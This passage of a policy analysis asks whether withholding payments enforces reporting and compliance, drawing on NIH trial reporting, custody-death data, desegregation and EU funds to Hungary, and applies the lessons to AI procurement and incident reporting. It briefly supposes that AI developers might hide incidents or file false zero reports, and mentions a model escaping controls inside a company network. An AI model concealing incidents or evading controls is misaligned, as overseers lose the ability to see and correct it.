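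Larivière and Sugimoto's 2018 analysis in Nature is consistent with enforcement increasing compliance. They found that about two-thirds of the more than 1.3 million papers covered by twelve funders' open-access rules were free to read, according to infoDOCKET's *Do Authors Comply When Funders Enforce Open Access to Research* (2018). The share was about 90% for both the NIH and Wellcome, but 23% for a Canadian funder of social sciences and humanities. Withholding money cannot explain the whole gap, because medical researchers also have a well-established public archive and different publishing habits.

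Some of the remaining failures were outside the researchers' control. Information Today's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* reports that Wellcome and five other funders had paid more than £765,000 in fees for almost 400 articles from 2014–15 that never appeared in the archive, and attributes this mainly to publishers. Penalizing the researcher does little when the publisher has to act. Government AI purchasing has the same problem when an agency buys through a reseller.

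### Clinical trial results

Most scientists want people to read their papers, but they may be less eager to report clinical trial results, because this takes more work and may show that a treatment failed. Trial reporting is closer to AI safety testing in that respect. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must generally post results within a year of collecting the main data. The law also directs the NIH to stop funding recipients that fail to report. A later NIH policy extended the duty to every trial funded by a grant that researchers applied for in January 2017 or later.

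For years researchers faced few consequences for ignoring the law. A Duke University team found that only 8.1% of NIH-funded trials had reported within a year, compared with 17% of industry trials, whose sponsors did not depend on grants (Medical Xpress, 2015). The risk of losing public money evidently has little effect if the funder does not check whether researchers report.

The NIH's reporting record had improved by the time its inspector general examined all 72 of its trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results...* found that researchers had reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12, and not at all for 25. The NIH had kept funding new work by researchers who had not reported their results.

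The NIH then made two changes. In October 2021 it began blocking grantees from submitting their annual progress report, and so from getting the next year's money, until they prove that they have registered their trials and reported any results that are due. In July 2022 it began contacting late researchers directly, first through the institute that funded them and then through a central office. If a researcher did not respond within 60 days, the NIH could suspend the grant.

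Michael Lauer, the official in charge of NIH grants, published newer figures in *NIH Clinical Trials Reporting Compliance* (2023). CenterWatch's *NIH Considers Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines* reports that these figures look far better than the audit's on one measure and worse on the other.

| | Inspector general's audit | NIH's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 72, run by NIH staff or grantees | 530, run by grantees |
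| When results were due | 2019 and 2020 | Fiscal years 2020 to 2022 |
| Reported at all | 65% | 96% |
| Reported on time | 49% | 37% |

The increase in reporting from 65% to 96% can't be attributed to the gate with confidence. Once a sponsor reports a trial, it stays reported, so a later count will tend to be higher even if the funder does nothing. In the Duke data, the share of NIH-funded trials with results rose from 8.1% after one year to 38.9% after five, long before the gate existed. A trial due in 2020 could have been unreported when the auditors checked and reported by the time of Lauer's count only because more time had passed.

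The on-time share doesn't have this problem, because a trial that misses its deadline always counts as late. But the fall from 49% to 37% doesn't show that the gate made reporting worse. Lauer's count includes about 56 trials due in fiscal 2020, and researchers reported only 29% of them on time. The audit found 49% for roughly the same period. All of these trials were due before the NIH introduced the gate, so the 20-point difference must come mainly from which trials each count included. The audit included some trials run by NIH staff, while Lauer counted only trials run by grantees. The newer NIH policy also covered few trials at first, and the first to fall due must have been short.

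The fairest comparison is between years within Lauer's count. MedPath's *NIH Releases Data Showing More Clinical Trial Sponsors Are Reporting Results* gives the on-time share as 29% in fiscal 2020, 34% in 2021 and 41% in 2022. (Another news report gives 45% for 2022, but 41% fits better with the overall figure of 37%.) The gate started in October 2021, the first month of fiscal 2022. The share rose five points in the year before the gate and seven points in its first year, so the gate may have had a small effect, or an existing trend may have continued.

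Delays also got shorter. According to Informa Connect's *NIH mulls “enforcement actions” for firms that miss trial result publication timelines*, the typical time to report fell from 740 days for 2020 to 400 days for 2022, about five weeks past the deadline. However, the most recent trials had not had time to become several years late.

Public pressure may explain part of the trend. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, had been publishing reviews of how well universities reported their trials. It found that the share of unreported trials fell from 30% in 2019 to 7% in 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. It made the second count in February 2021, eight months before the gate.

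The evidence for direct contact is somewhat better. The NIH told GAO that the new procedure had brought 235 late grantees into compliance with the registration and reporting rules by November 2022, according to passages reproduced in TranspariMED's *NIH blocks projects of two researchers*. Some would have complied anyway, but probably fewer within about four months, given how slowly the older trials had reported. One compliance officer was monitoring all the grantees.

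The NIH also told GAO that it had never suspended a grant over trial reporting. It had used a real penalty only against its own staff. When two in-house researchers missed the deadline, the NIH refused to approve any new research by them, and both then reported. By December 2022, in-house researchers had reported all 49 of their trials with results due that year. The NIH has more power over its employees than over a university, and it had recently gained the right to dismiss them for failing to report.

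### What a payment gate can and cannot do

When researchers must prove they have reported before they receive their next payment, much of the work of enforcement moves from the funder to them. Under the ordinary system, an official has to notice a missing report, write to the researcher and decide whether to punish a respected laboratory. This shift may help explain how the NIH could tighten its rules without suspending anyone, although grantees could still face delays.

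An annual funding check is poorly suited to enforcing short deadlines. GAO's *NIH Biomedical Research* found that researchers registered 16% to 18% of NIH-funded trials late in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2022, with no sign of improvement. GAO suggests that the reforms may not have had time to work, and some of these trials may have been exempt from the NIH policy. Another likely reason is that a researcher who registers four months late can still have proof ready for the annual check, which confirms that the trial is registered but does not penalise the delay.

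Withholding payment also requires that there be a payment left to withhold. A trial's results can fall due after its grant has ended, because researchers have a year to report them. Wellcome reduces this problem by holding back the final payment. In August 2024, 959 final progress reports to the NIH were overdue, according to GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2025). For 656 of them, the project had ended more than a year earlier, and the NIH had not formally closed the award and recorded the failure, although its own policy required it to. Yet the overdue reports came to only about 0.2% of awards. Most researchers file a final report even though no further instalment depends on it, perhaps because they expect to apply for another grant.

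### The fines that the FDA has not used

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, enforces the 2007 law against companies as well as universities. It can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for missing results. By March 2024 it had never imposed such a fine, according to UAEM (2024).

The FDA has preferred to send letters, and has sent few of them. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent a gentler message to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily for over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack acceptable results. By the agency's own analysis, about 30% of the trials that the law probably covers have no results posted.

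This 30% and the 4% missing from the NIH's count come from groups too different to show that funding conditions work better than fines. The FDA's figure covers a wider range of sponsors, some of which no longer exist, while the NIH counted only recent trials by people it was funding.

Individual letters do seem to work at both agencies. UAEM reported in an earlier paper that the FDA's formal notices, then only five, had been "highly successful in yielding compliance". UAEM has some reason to emphasise this success because it wants the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. The FDA may also have picked cases where it expected a response. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, say that missing reports usually result from staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible. The FDA's commissioner has suggested that some sponsors are hiding bad results. A reminder should be enough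 where the cause is turnover or confusion, but a sponsor that is hiding bad results has little reason to answer unless it expects a penalty.

### How similar are these recipients to frontier developers?

In all three fields, the authority could tell when a report was due. Hospitals bill Medicare for the patients they treat, papers appear in journals, and a registered trial has an expected end date. Compliance was highest when the report was also easy to prepare and payment automatically depended on it.

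Hospitals depend on the government far more than AI companies do. In the data Berlin and colleagues used, Medicare patients made up about half of an average hospital's inpatient discharges. Anthropic expected public customers to provide less than 1% of its revenue. A hospital would find it very hard to give up Medicare to avoid a reporting rule, while Anthropic has already given up Pentagon contracts over a different demand.

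The hospital case is still relevant because the penalty was small and only had to exceed the cost of reporting. A large developer that already publishes a safety plan and test summaries under California law is in much the same position as an accredited hospital in 2004. If a federal agency deducted a small amount from each payment until it received copies of those documents, most developers that wanted to keep the contract would probably send them. Developers would need a stronger reason to run new and expensive tests, which would be more like the hip and knee surveys.

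NIH and Wellcome grantees resemble university AI groups more than frontier developers, because grantees and university groups both return to the same few funders and would struggle to replace them. A public computing programme could adopt the NIH's renewal rule almost unchanged, refusing to renew a group's computing time until it has filed its safety report. The government would learn little from these reports about the most capable models.

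Drug companies that sponsor trials most resemble frontier AI developers, because they test products they hope to sell and a bad result can cost them far more than a late report. But there is the least evidence about these companies, because the NIH's funding condition does not apply to trials they pay for themselves and the FDA has not fined them for failing to report.

AI purchasers could borrow another idea from clinical trials. Sponsors have to register a trial before they know its results, so anyone checking the database can see when a result is missing. An agency could similarly require a developer to list its planned safety tests in advance, and withhold a payment if it doesn't receive all the results. This would not work for incidents such as break-ins or thefts of model weights, which nobody can register beforehand. Checking compliance before each quarterly payment also would not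 enforce a 72-hour deadline, because a developer could report an incident two months late and still have its paperwork in order when the next payment was due.

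## What happens when the penalty is never used?

An unused penalty can leave a government knowing less than it did before. In 2014 Congress let the Justice Department cut a state's grant for failing to report deaths in custody. The department has never done so. But its lawyers decided that the new penalty disqualified the statistical agency that had been collecting the reports, and the data got much worse. The department did apply the penalties in two other criminal justice laws, but they achieved little. Most states accepted one penalty rather than comply, and Congress suspended the other after nearly every state had missed the deadline.

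### How a penalty moved the data

The Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2000 required states that took a federal grant for building prisons to promise quarterly reports on people who died during arrest, on the way to jail or behind bars. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) collected the figures for prisons and jails directly from the institutions. James (2023), in the Congressional Research Service study *Death in Custody Reporting Act*, puts the average annual response rate at 98% for local jails and 100% for state prisons. The grant was last funded in 2001 and the act expired in 2006, but BJS kept collecting the figures until 2019. For most of that time, jails and prisons answered even though no funding depended on it.

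Deaths during arrest were much harder to count. The United States has nearly 18,000 police agencies, and BJS relied on a coordinator in each state to find the cases. The programme caught about half of the estimated deaths between 2003 and 2011, and BJS suspended it in 2014. Mike Planty, a former deputy director of BJS, told The Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organisation, that police lawyers had phoned to ask "do we have to?" His account appears in its investigation *Why Doesn’t the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?*

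Congress responded in December 2014 with a new version of the act, confusingly named the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013. It allowed the department to take up to 10% of a state's Justice Assistance Grant, which pays for local criminal justice work such as defending people who cannot afford a lawyer. The data then deteriorated in five steps:

1. The department's lawyers concluded that BJS could no longer collect the reports. BJS may use its data only for statistics and research. Under the 2000 act a state merely promised to report, but under the new one the department has to examine a state's reports to decide whether to cut its grant.
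2. The department gave the job to the Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA), which hands out the grant and had much less experience of collecting statistics.
3. The department read the new act as requiring reports from states, so BJA asked state governments instead of asking jails directly. Many states had no law that made a sheriff or police chief answer them.
4. BJA had planned to check the states' figures against news reports, and to make each state submit a plan for collecting data. New leaders under the first Trump administration dropped this proposal because they thought it demanded more than the act did.
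5. BJA started collecting in October 2019. The White House budget office decided that the two collections overlapped too much, and BJS closed its own in March 2021.

BJS had to compare the two sets of data for the budget office. It delivered the comparison in May 2021, six weeks after shutting down the better collection.

Critics dispute the lawyers' reasoning. The 2000 act also depended on a grant, and BJS collected data under it without trouble. BJS also works on the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which has penalties of its own. Ethan Corey, a journalist who has reported on deaths in custody, told The Marshall Project that a legitimate legal concern may have turned into an excuse to stop paying for an expensive programme. James thinks the difference between promising to report and having one's reports judged might explain the lawyers' view. If Corey is right, the department wanted to end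 the programme anyway and used the penalty as an excuse.

### What the new collector missed

Both agencies collected reports on prisons and jails for the last three months of 2019. States and institutions reported 1,264 deaths to BJS and 744 to BJA. Part of this gap arose because six states, which reported 169 deaths to BJS, had not accepted the grant and did not have to report to BJA. In the other states, BJA still missed 351 of 1,095 deaths, or about a third. Some of these omissions may be due to confusion in the new system's first quarter.

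Many of the deaths missing from BJA's data were in states that had filed a report. Eleven states told BJA that they had no prison deaths that quarter, although BJS had received reports of 152. Twelve states and the District of Columbia told BJA that they had no jail deaths, although BJS knew of 87. All of these jurisdictions would have received their money if payment had depended only on filing a report.

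| Deaths | Compared with | Share that reached BJA |
|---|---|---|
| State prisons, October to December 2019 | Reports to BJS | 66% |
| Local jails, October to December 2019 | Reports to BJS | 39% |
| State prisons, fiscal 2022 | A separate federal count of prisoners | About 80% |
| During arrest, fiscal 2022 | Two databases built from news reports | 42% |
| Prisoners in three southern states, 2019 to 2023 | A university's database | 62% |

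The last row comes from The Marshall Project, which searched the federal records for the names of people who had died behind bars in Louisiana, Alabama and South Carolina, using a database at Loyola University. It found 96% of them in BJS's records for 2015 to 2019 but only 62% in BJA's later records. This is the best evidence of a decline, because it checks both agencies' records against an outside source and covers several years. The pandemic may explain some of the decline, since it caused many deaths in the later period and strained the institutions that had to report them.

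The damage was mainly to the data on prisons and jails. BJA found 42% of deaths during arrest, only a little below the half that BJS used to find, and neither agency ever had a good way to count these deaths.

BJA's records were also incomplete. GAO's *Deaths in Custody*, testimony to Congress from September 2022, compared the states' reports for fiscal 2021 with public sources and found nearly 1,000 deaths that states had potentially failed to report. Of the records that states did send, 70% lacked at least one required item, such as the person's age or a description of what happened. Some of these gaps were unavoidable, because a state may have to report before a coroner has finished an autopsy, but others could have been avoided. Virginia's records give the name "Decedent" for more than two-thirds of the people who died. The record for George Floyd, whom a police officer was convicted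 of murdering, puts his death in a category meant for killings by civilians.

### The state pays, but the sheriff has the records

In September 2022 the Justice Department said it had not cut any state's grant because states might have no way to make local governments report, and local governments often know more about deaths in jails and during arrests. A cut would take money from the state when a sheriff failed to report, and it might not affect the sheriff.

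In Louisiana, for example, local police must report a death to the state before the state can report it to Washington, and a state official conceded that they don't always do this. More than 450 of the 681 missing deaths that The Marshall Project identified nationwide were in Louisiana, partly because researchers there keep unusually good records of their own. For Mississippi, the federal records contained only one jail death for the whole period. State officials said that local agencies were not taking part and did not understand the law.

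Jeffrey Sedgwick, a former director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, doubts that the penalty could change much even if the department used it. Some local agencies get little or no money from the grant, and he says they ask, "What's in it for me?" They might find it cheaper to accept a funding cut than to pay for proper reporting.

James sets out several remedies. Congress could extend the penalty to local governments that receive the grant, or pay a bonus to states that pass laws requiring local agencies to report. It could also remove the penalty, which the department has never imposed. Removing it might let the department return the data collection to BJS, whose earlier collection worked.

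The department has chosen to improve the existing system. In December 2023 it issued guidelines for judging whether a state complies, and it now requires each state to submit a reporting plan with its grant application. It still has not used the penalty, according to *Byrne JAG Penalty Bills*, a guide from NCJA, the association of state agencies that manage the money.

### Cuts that states have learned to live with

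The same grant carries another 10% penalty, which the department must apply. The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 set national standards for state registries of sex offenders. A state that fails to "substantially implement" them loses part of its grant every year until it does.

The Justice Department made the first funding cuts in fiscal 2012. By October 2012, 16 states had met the national sex offender law's standards, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Still Resisting National Sex Offender Law* (2012). In December 2025, 18 states were listed in *Substantially Implemented*, kept by the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that judges compliance. That was only two more than in 2012, although states that did not comply had been certain to lose funding throughout those thirteen years.

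States had a financial reason to accept the cut. Texas estimated that compliance would cost at least $38 million, while the penalty was $1.4 million a year, so it could take the cut for 27 years before losing as much as it would have spent. Prison Legal News' *Some States Resist Implementing Adam Walsh Act Requirements* reports that federal officials replied that the law costs less than most states estimate. Several states also disliked the standards themselves. Nebraska legislators objected to registering juveniles for life, and California wanted to keep assessing each offender's risk instead of sorting people by conviction.

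The 10% penalty takes less than 10% of a state's whole grant. *BJA FY25 Invited to Apply*, from the Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA), explains that the penalty applies only to the state government's share, after the state has passed on what it owes to local governments. A penalised state can also ask for the money back if it spends it on meeting the standards, and a state that gets it back loses only the freedom to spend it on something else. In March 2026 BJA offered to return about $3.9 million this way and expected to make 22 awards, averaging about $176,000 each.

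President Trump has since tried to put more funding at risk for states that fall short on sex offender registration. In a July 2025 executive order, he told four departments to reassess their discretionary grants to these states, according to *State Compliance with the Sex Offender Registry and Notification Act* (McFadden, 2025). The four include the housing and transport departments, whose grants have little to do with registries, so a state that lost one of those grants would have a reasonable case in court.

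Under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, states could lose 5% of their federal prison grants if they did not meet national standards. The Justice Department later created a system of audits that Congress had not foreseen, and states could not complete the work before the penalties began. The National Criminal Justice Association says that nearly every state therefore lost 5% of three grants in fiscal 2014, 2015 and 2016. A state that could not certify compliance could instead give an "assurance", a promise to keep working towards it. In December 2016 Congress set an end date for these assurances, suspended the penalties on most states for three years, and exempted one of the three grants altogether.

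### Why agencies hesitate to withhold

Congress let a federal department withhold grants as early as 1890, but agencies have rarely done so since. In *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, Pasachoff (2014) argues that agencies should threaten to withhold grants more often. She challenges four common explanations for their reluctance, though she notes that there is little evidence of what officials think.

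The most obvious worry about cutting a grant is that it hurts the people the grant should help. A crime victim has no control over whether a sheriff files a report. Pasachoff replies that when a state breaks a grant's conditions, its residents are already losing something, and they may gain overall if a cut makes the state comply. An agency can also withhold only part of the money, release it when the problem is fixed, or sometimes give it to another recipient. The usual alternatives to a cut carry financial risks too, because a state that defies a court order can be fined.

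Officials may also avoid using the penalty out of respect for the states' independence. Pasachoff thinks enforcement shows more respect, because it treats the state as a competent partner that agreed to the terms. Many breaches come from poor management and involve no policy choice that deserves protection. A state that dislikes a condition should oppose it while Congress is writing the law, or refuse the grant.

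Agencies' own habits also discourage enforcement. Grant officers make their careers by giving money away, work closely with the people who receive it, and fear losing influence if they stop paying. Agencies also have too few staff to police every recipient. Pasachoff points out that other federal officials, such as inspectors general, see enforcement as their job, and that an agency may have the most influence when it shows it will act. She suggests dividing grant offices so that some staff help recipients while others review their compliance.

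The last explanation is political pressure, since members of Congress defend their state's money and presidents want its votes. Pasachoff answers that the same pressures hinder lawsuits and fines. Politicians also have competing interests. A senator from another state may want the withheld money for that state, and a state official who favours the federal programme may welcome a threat that frightens the state's legislature.

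She argues for funding cuts largely because cutting one recipient's funding deters others, which can make an otherwise costly threat credible. Her main example is the desegregation of Southern schools in the late 1960s. Federal officials ordered an end to funding for many districts that refused to desegregate, and the threat helped persuade others to do so.

### How well her case holds up

Pasachoff thinks cutting funds is appropriate when a recipient persistently mismanages a programme, disputes what the terms mean or refuses to follow them, but not when it is trying in good faith to meet a difficult condition. She thinks cuts work best when the recipient controls whether the condition is met.

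By this test, the Justice Department had a good reason not to penalise states for missing jail deaths, but a much weaker one for missing prison deaths, because states run their own prisons. The eleven states that reported no prison deaths to BJA could have copied the figures their prisons had sent to BJS. After allowing for a difficult first quarter, the department could have warned those states and then cut the grant of any that kept sending false zeros. That would have given other states a reason to check their own reports.

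Pasachoff also wants Congress to specify smaller, partial cuts, so that agencies will be more willing to make them. The deaths law already had such a cut, but the department never imposed it. The registry law's cut was the same percentage of the same grant, and the department imposed it every year because the statute left no choice. Making a cut mandatory therefore seems to matter more than making it small if Congress wants an agency to withhold money.

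The registry law poses more of a problem for Pasachoff's argument about signals. Every state could see the department punishing the others, but almost none changed course. Pasachoff accepts that recipients may treat a partial cut as a fine and budget for it, but she still expects smaller cuts to do more good than harm. That seems too optimistic for the registry. When a penalty is reliable, recipients know they will lose the money if they don't comply, but this gives a state no reason to comply if it would rather lose the money.

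The prison rape law supports her warning about recipients that cannot comply in time. It also suggests that politics is a bigger obstacle than she acknowledges, at least when a penalty hits nearly everyone. She hopes politicians will disagree, but that requires some states to gain while others lose, and in 2014 almost every state stood to lose.

### Who should collect AI incident reports

An agency that buys AI could easily make the Justice Department's mistake. It could have its contracting officers collect incident reports because they control the payments, but few of them could tell a serious loss of control from a software fault. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would be a better choice. It could tell the contracting officer whether a developer had filed a complete report on time, and the officer could withhold payment if it hadn't.

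The law that restricted the Bureau of Justice Statistics applies to criminal justice statistics, so it would not stop CAISI from passing on this information. Congress should still explicitly allow the collector to do so. The 2013 act added a penalty without saying who should collect the data, and left the Justice Department's lawyers to work out the consequences. California already divides collection and enforcement between its emergency office and its attorney general.

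The officials who control payment should also not see the contents of most reports, because a developer might hide an incident if it thought it would lose the contract by admitting one. In 2016 a task force of state and local police agencies rejected a plan for the FBI to collect data on arrest-related deaths, partly because, according to James, members feared the department would "punish" agencies that had deaths to report. The contract should therefore state that the penalty is for failing to report. A contracting agency would still need to hear quickly about any incident that affected its own systems, and it could hardly promise to ignore what it learned.

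The reporting duty also has to reach the company that has the information. If an agency buys a model through a reseller and fines the reseller for the developer's missing reports, it puts the reseller in the same position as Louisiana's state government. A flow-down term can require the developer to report directly to whoever collects the reports. The agency would then need a penalty that affects the developer, such as removal from the list of models that resellers may supply.

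False reports of zero incidents would be harder to prevent. Even if a developer had to certify every quarter that it had no incidents, someone would still have to check. In a 2015 trial, the Bureau of Justice Statistics searched news articles for deaths during arrest, then asked police and coroners to confirm them and add any others. The news search found 89% of the 424 deaths. Reporters are much less likely to hear about a model that escapes its controls inside a company's own network, so whoever collects the reports would have to rely more on audits and whistleblowers.

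All of this takes money and skilled staff. The 2013 act provided no grants to help states collect the data, and the department has said BJA lacks the expertise to search public sources itself. If Congress creates a federal system for AI incidents, it should keep any working state system running alongside it for at least a year and compare the two before closing either.

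## Does withholding aid change what governments and institutions do?

Conditional money can change what recipients do as well as what they report, but recipients tend to change only as much as the funder demands and can see. In the 1960s, the threat of losing new federal money pushed some Southern US school districts and many hospitals to reduce racial segregation. Conditional World Bank loans have a weaker record. Hungary carried out most of the reforms the European Union wanted only after voters replaced its government.

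### What it cost to desegregate a school

The US Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954. Ten years later, in the average Southern district that was not under a court order, fewer than 1% of Black pupils shared a school with white pupils. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then barred racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and in 1965 Congress created Title I, a large new grant for educating poor children. Districts that stayed segregated now risked losing a lot of federal money. By 1966 the share of Black pupils in mixed schools had risen to about 18%. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2010) estimated how much of this early change the money caused.

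The largest grants went to poor districts, where white residents may have felt differently about desegregation, so simply comparing districts with large and small grants would be misleading. Comparing equally poor districts in different states gets around this problem, because they could have different sums at stake. For each poor child, a district received half of what its state had spent on an average pupil two years earlier.

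Suppose, with invented figures, that the grant is $600 per poor child in one state and $900 in another. Each state has a district where 20% of children are poor and one where 50% are. Averaged over all pupils, the grant is $120 and $300 in the first state's districts, and $180 and $450 in the second's. The poorer district therefore has $180 more per pupil at stake than the other district in the first state, and $270 more in the second. If poor districts everywhere are more hostile to desegregation, that affects the comparison between districts equally in both states, and if one state is more hostile than the other, that affects both of its districts equally. So if the difference in desegregation between the poorer district and the other one is greater in the second state, the extra $90 per pupil is the likely reason.

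Cascio and colleagues applied this method to 916 districts in ten states for the 1966–67 school year. Controlling directly for local attitudes, for example with each county's 1948 vote for Strom Thurmond, a segregationist presidential candidate, made little difference to the results. The method could still fail if state governments treated their rich and poor districts differently. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, gave state money to districts that lost Title I funds by defying the law, but leaving Alabama out hardly changed the results. The size of a district's later grant also did not significantly predict how far it had desegregated by 1964, before the programme existed.

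The table gives estimates from the 2009 working paper, in 2007 dollars. The last column assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the grant.

| Outcome in 1966 | Each extra $100 per pupil | Average grant of $277 per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| "Token" desegregation: under 2% of Black pupils in mixed schools | 8.4 points less likely | 23 points less likely |
| 2% to 6% of Black pupils in mixed schools | 12.9 points more likely | 36 points more likely |
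| Black and white teachers in the same school | 6.7 points more likely | 19 points more likely |
| District under a court order | 6.6 points less likely | 18 points less likely |

The result for teachers is the least certain, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that the money explains about 36% of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. Other pressures, including the risk of lawsuits, were growing at the same time.

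Federal money led school boards to desegregate only about as much as the government required. In 1966, most districts had to go beyond token desegregation but could qualify with fewer than 10% of their Black pupils in mixed schools. Larger grants did not significantly increase the share of districts reaching any level of desegregation above 6%.

The average Southern district would have needed a grant of about $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation. That was more than four times the average grant and 72% of typical district spending per pupil. The grants still led nearly a quarter of districts to take this step, because some were much closer to changing than the average district.

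Federal officials carried out the threat, but only some of the time. By 1966 they had delayed or ended funding for over 20% of districts. In South Carolina, where the researchers could check districts against the federal rules, every district that met the rules got its money on time. Officials delayed payment to only about 28% of those that seemed to fall short. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a funder could make silence unprofitable by punishing one in seven detected breaches.

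Districts with more money at stake in 1966 were still less likely to be under a court order in 1970, but by 1972 the effect had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. The Nixon administration had stopped withholding funds in 1969, and later court orders integrated schools far more thoroughly than the grants had. But the funding rules contained the first consistent standards for desegregation plans, written by federal officials, and the Supreme Court drew directly on those standards in 1968. An AI purchasing clause that defines a complete safety report could similarly give lawmakers a tested definition, even if few developers change their behavior because of it.

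### Hospitals before Medicare

The Civil Rights Act applied to hospitals too, but at first they largely ignored it. The civil rights lawyer Michael Meltsner recalls in WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care* that "really almost nothing happened," because hospitals did not yet rely heavily on federal money. Congress changed that in July 1965 by creating Medicare, which would begin paying hospitals on 1 July 1966. According to The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation*, an initial push for voluntary desegregation had failed by mid-1965. The Johnson administration then decided to keep segregated hospitals out of Medicare.

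In April 1966, fewer than half of hospitals nationally, and only 25% in the South, met the standard, according to an American Public Health Association (APHA) conference abstract. The health department recruited hundreds of volunteers from across the federal government to inspect thousands of hospitals, with help from civil rights activists. *Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (2023), a set of teaching cases from HFMA, describes the test they could apply on a visit, which was whether admitting clerks assigned patients to rooms without regard to race. Clerks could not ask patients whether they minded sharing with someone of another race. Southern senators wanted an exception for seriously ill patients who felt strongly about sharing, which would have made the test much harder to apply.

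A federal audit in 1972 concluded that the campaign had virtually eliminated overt discrimination but that subtler forms persisted. Researchers disagree about whether it improved Black patients' health. An earlier study by Almond, Chay and Greenstone, which Cascio and colleagues cite, argued that hospital desegregation narrowed the gap between Black and white infant death rates. In *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2020) used differences in when Medicare certified hospitals across counties in five Deep South states, and found that access to a certified hospital had no effect on the gap. In an early version, they wrote that this was consistent with descriptions of the changes as "only cosmetic".

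That phrase overstates the evidence. Infant deaths depend on much besides hospital admissions, and better care for elderly Medicare patients would not appear in infant death figures. But the study suggests that a hospital could pass inspection without treating its Black patients as well as its white ones. Similarly, an AI developer could file every report its contract requires without changing its internal safety practices.

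### Loans that kept coming

In the 1980s, aid to poor countries shifted from paying for roads and dams to paying for changes in policy. A World Bank "adjustment loan" gave a government money in return for economic reforms. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) studied 220 of these reform programmes and found that success depended on politics inside the borrowing country.

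Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between any measure of the lender's effort and a programme's success once they allowed for the effect that a programme's prospects can have on effort. Some measures were closely correlated with success before this adjustment, but lenders may work hardest where reform already looks likely, or give up on programmes that are failing. The result supports a common conclusion of earlier case studies, that conditional lending works when a country has already decided to reform.

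Dollar and Svensson's finding is weaker evidence against conditions than it may seem. They asked whether the lender's efforts made reform succeed, but a lender can prepare and supervise a programme carefully and still be unwilling to stop paying. Cascio and colleagues instead measured what happened when recipients had more money to lose.

*What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2005) gives a reason to think lenders were often unwilling to withhold loans. Easterly studied countries that repeatedly received adjustment loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) between 1980 and 1999. None of the 20 that received the most loans achieved both reasonable growth and sound policies across the board. About half of all recipients had severe economic distortions, however many loans they had received. Because countries in trouble ask for more loans, Easterly used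 a statistical method to separate the effect of lending from the effect of need, and he still found no improvement in policy or growth. A government that had received several loans without reforming could reasonably expect another, whatever its loan contracts required.

Lenders were also more lenient with borrowers that had powerful allies. Randall Stone found in 2004 that the IMF suspended African countries for shorter periods if they had close ties to major donors. Christopher Kilby found in 2009 that World Bank payments depended less on a country's economic performance if its government was aligned with the United States. An AI company that an administration regards as an ally might expect the same leniency.

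### Hungary's frozen billions

The European Union has withheld money from one of its members on a scale that few aid donors have attempted. At the end of 2022 the Council of the EU, in which national governments vote, suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's "cohesion" funding for regional development because of concerns about corruption, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, separately held back other cohesion money over issues including the independence of the courts. It also held back pandemic recovery money until Hungary completed agreed reforms and investments, known as "milestones".

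| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council suspends cohesion funding over corruption | €6.3 billion withheld |
| December 2023 | Commission accepts a reform of the courts | €10.2 billion released |
| May 2026 | Commission reaches a deal with Hungary's new government | €16.4 billion promised, subject to reforms |
| October 2026 | Council ends its suspension | €4.2 billion released |
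| November 2026 | Commission finds 126 of 127 milestones met | Up to €10 billion, awaiting final approval |

The 2023 release looks most like a political bargain. At the time, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was threatening to veto EU aid to Ukraine and talks on its membership. Members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission of paying him to back down, and the Parliament sued, Euronews (2026) reports. The Commission answered that Hungary had delivered the court reforms it had asked for. Hungary did publish the final law on the day of the decision, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). The Commission also kept other money for Hungary frozen.

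In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recommended that the judges annul the release. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she argued that the Commission may not pay until the required laws are in force and effectively applied, and that it must show how the country has met each condition. Her opinion does not bind the court, and it addresses whether the Commission followed the rules, not why it paid. A funder might release money early because it wants a vote, or because it mistakes a new law for a working one. The Commission never published its decision, according to eucrim's *AG*, which made suspicion about its motives harder to dispel.

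Hungary's government then changed in May 2026, when Péter Magyar took office. By the end of the month he had a deal for the €16.4 billion, about 13% of Hungary's annual budget (IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026)). The largest part was €10 billion of recovery money, which Hungary would lose unless it carried out the plan by the end of August, according to Brussels Signal (2026). On the last day of August a minister announced that Hungary had done so, after adopting more than 100 pieces of legislation, many of them against corruption (Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026)).

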